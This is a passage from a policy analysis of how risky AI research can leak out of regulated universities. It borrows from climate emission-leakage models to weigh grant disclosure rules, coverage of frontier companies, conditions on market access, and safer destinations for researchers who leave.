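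A rule tied to a grant is easy to avoid if the researcher can do the restricted part of the project elsewhere. A funder could require recipients to declare related work at other institutions, as the US government did for pathogen research abroad in 2025. This would make it harder to divide a project between a university and a company. Some researchers might turn the grant down because of this requirement, so it would work best for funding they can't easily replace.

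Extending the same rule to companies would both raise coverage and reduce *d*, because a researcher who left a university would face similar review in the new job. The emissions studies support this. In the models that Chen and colleagues compared, covering another 10 percentage points of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly five points. Which countries join also matters. In one of those models, leakage from Europe through trade and competition fell from 28% to 3% when China also took part. For AI, covering the few companies that build frontier models would probably do more than adding hundreds of small colleges.

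Chen and colleagues describe models in which rules that covered only large companies shifted business toward smaller, dirtier ones. An AI rule that applied only to projects with large budgets or powerful models could similarly move risky work to small teams. A threshold based on what a project could do would be harder to avoid than one based on an organization's size, but also harder to enforce.

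Governments can also set conditions on access to their markets. Some climate policies charge importers for the emissions from making their goods, so foreign producers gain less from weaker rules in their own countries. In the models, these charges lowered the leakage rate by about eight percentage points. The FDA's requirements for foreign trial data and the EU's rules for AI models on its market similarly reduce the advantage of working under weaker rules elsewhere, but only for companies that want to sell in the US or the EU.

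If some researchers will leave whatever the rules are, making the places they go safer would lower *m*. The Ada Lovelace report urges company ethics committees to be more open about their decisions and to involve more outsiders. Companies could also strengthen their security, and charities could pay for confidential advice for people who work alone. These measures matter most when many people leave. If a fifth of the work moves and review cuts the risk of the rest by 40%, lowering *m* from 3 to 1.5 would turn an 8% increase in overall risk into a 22% reduction, without changing university rules.
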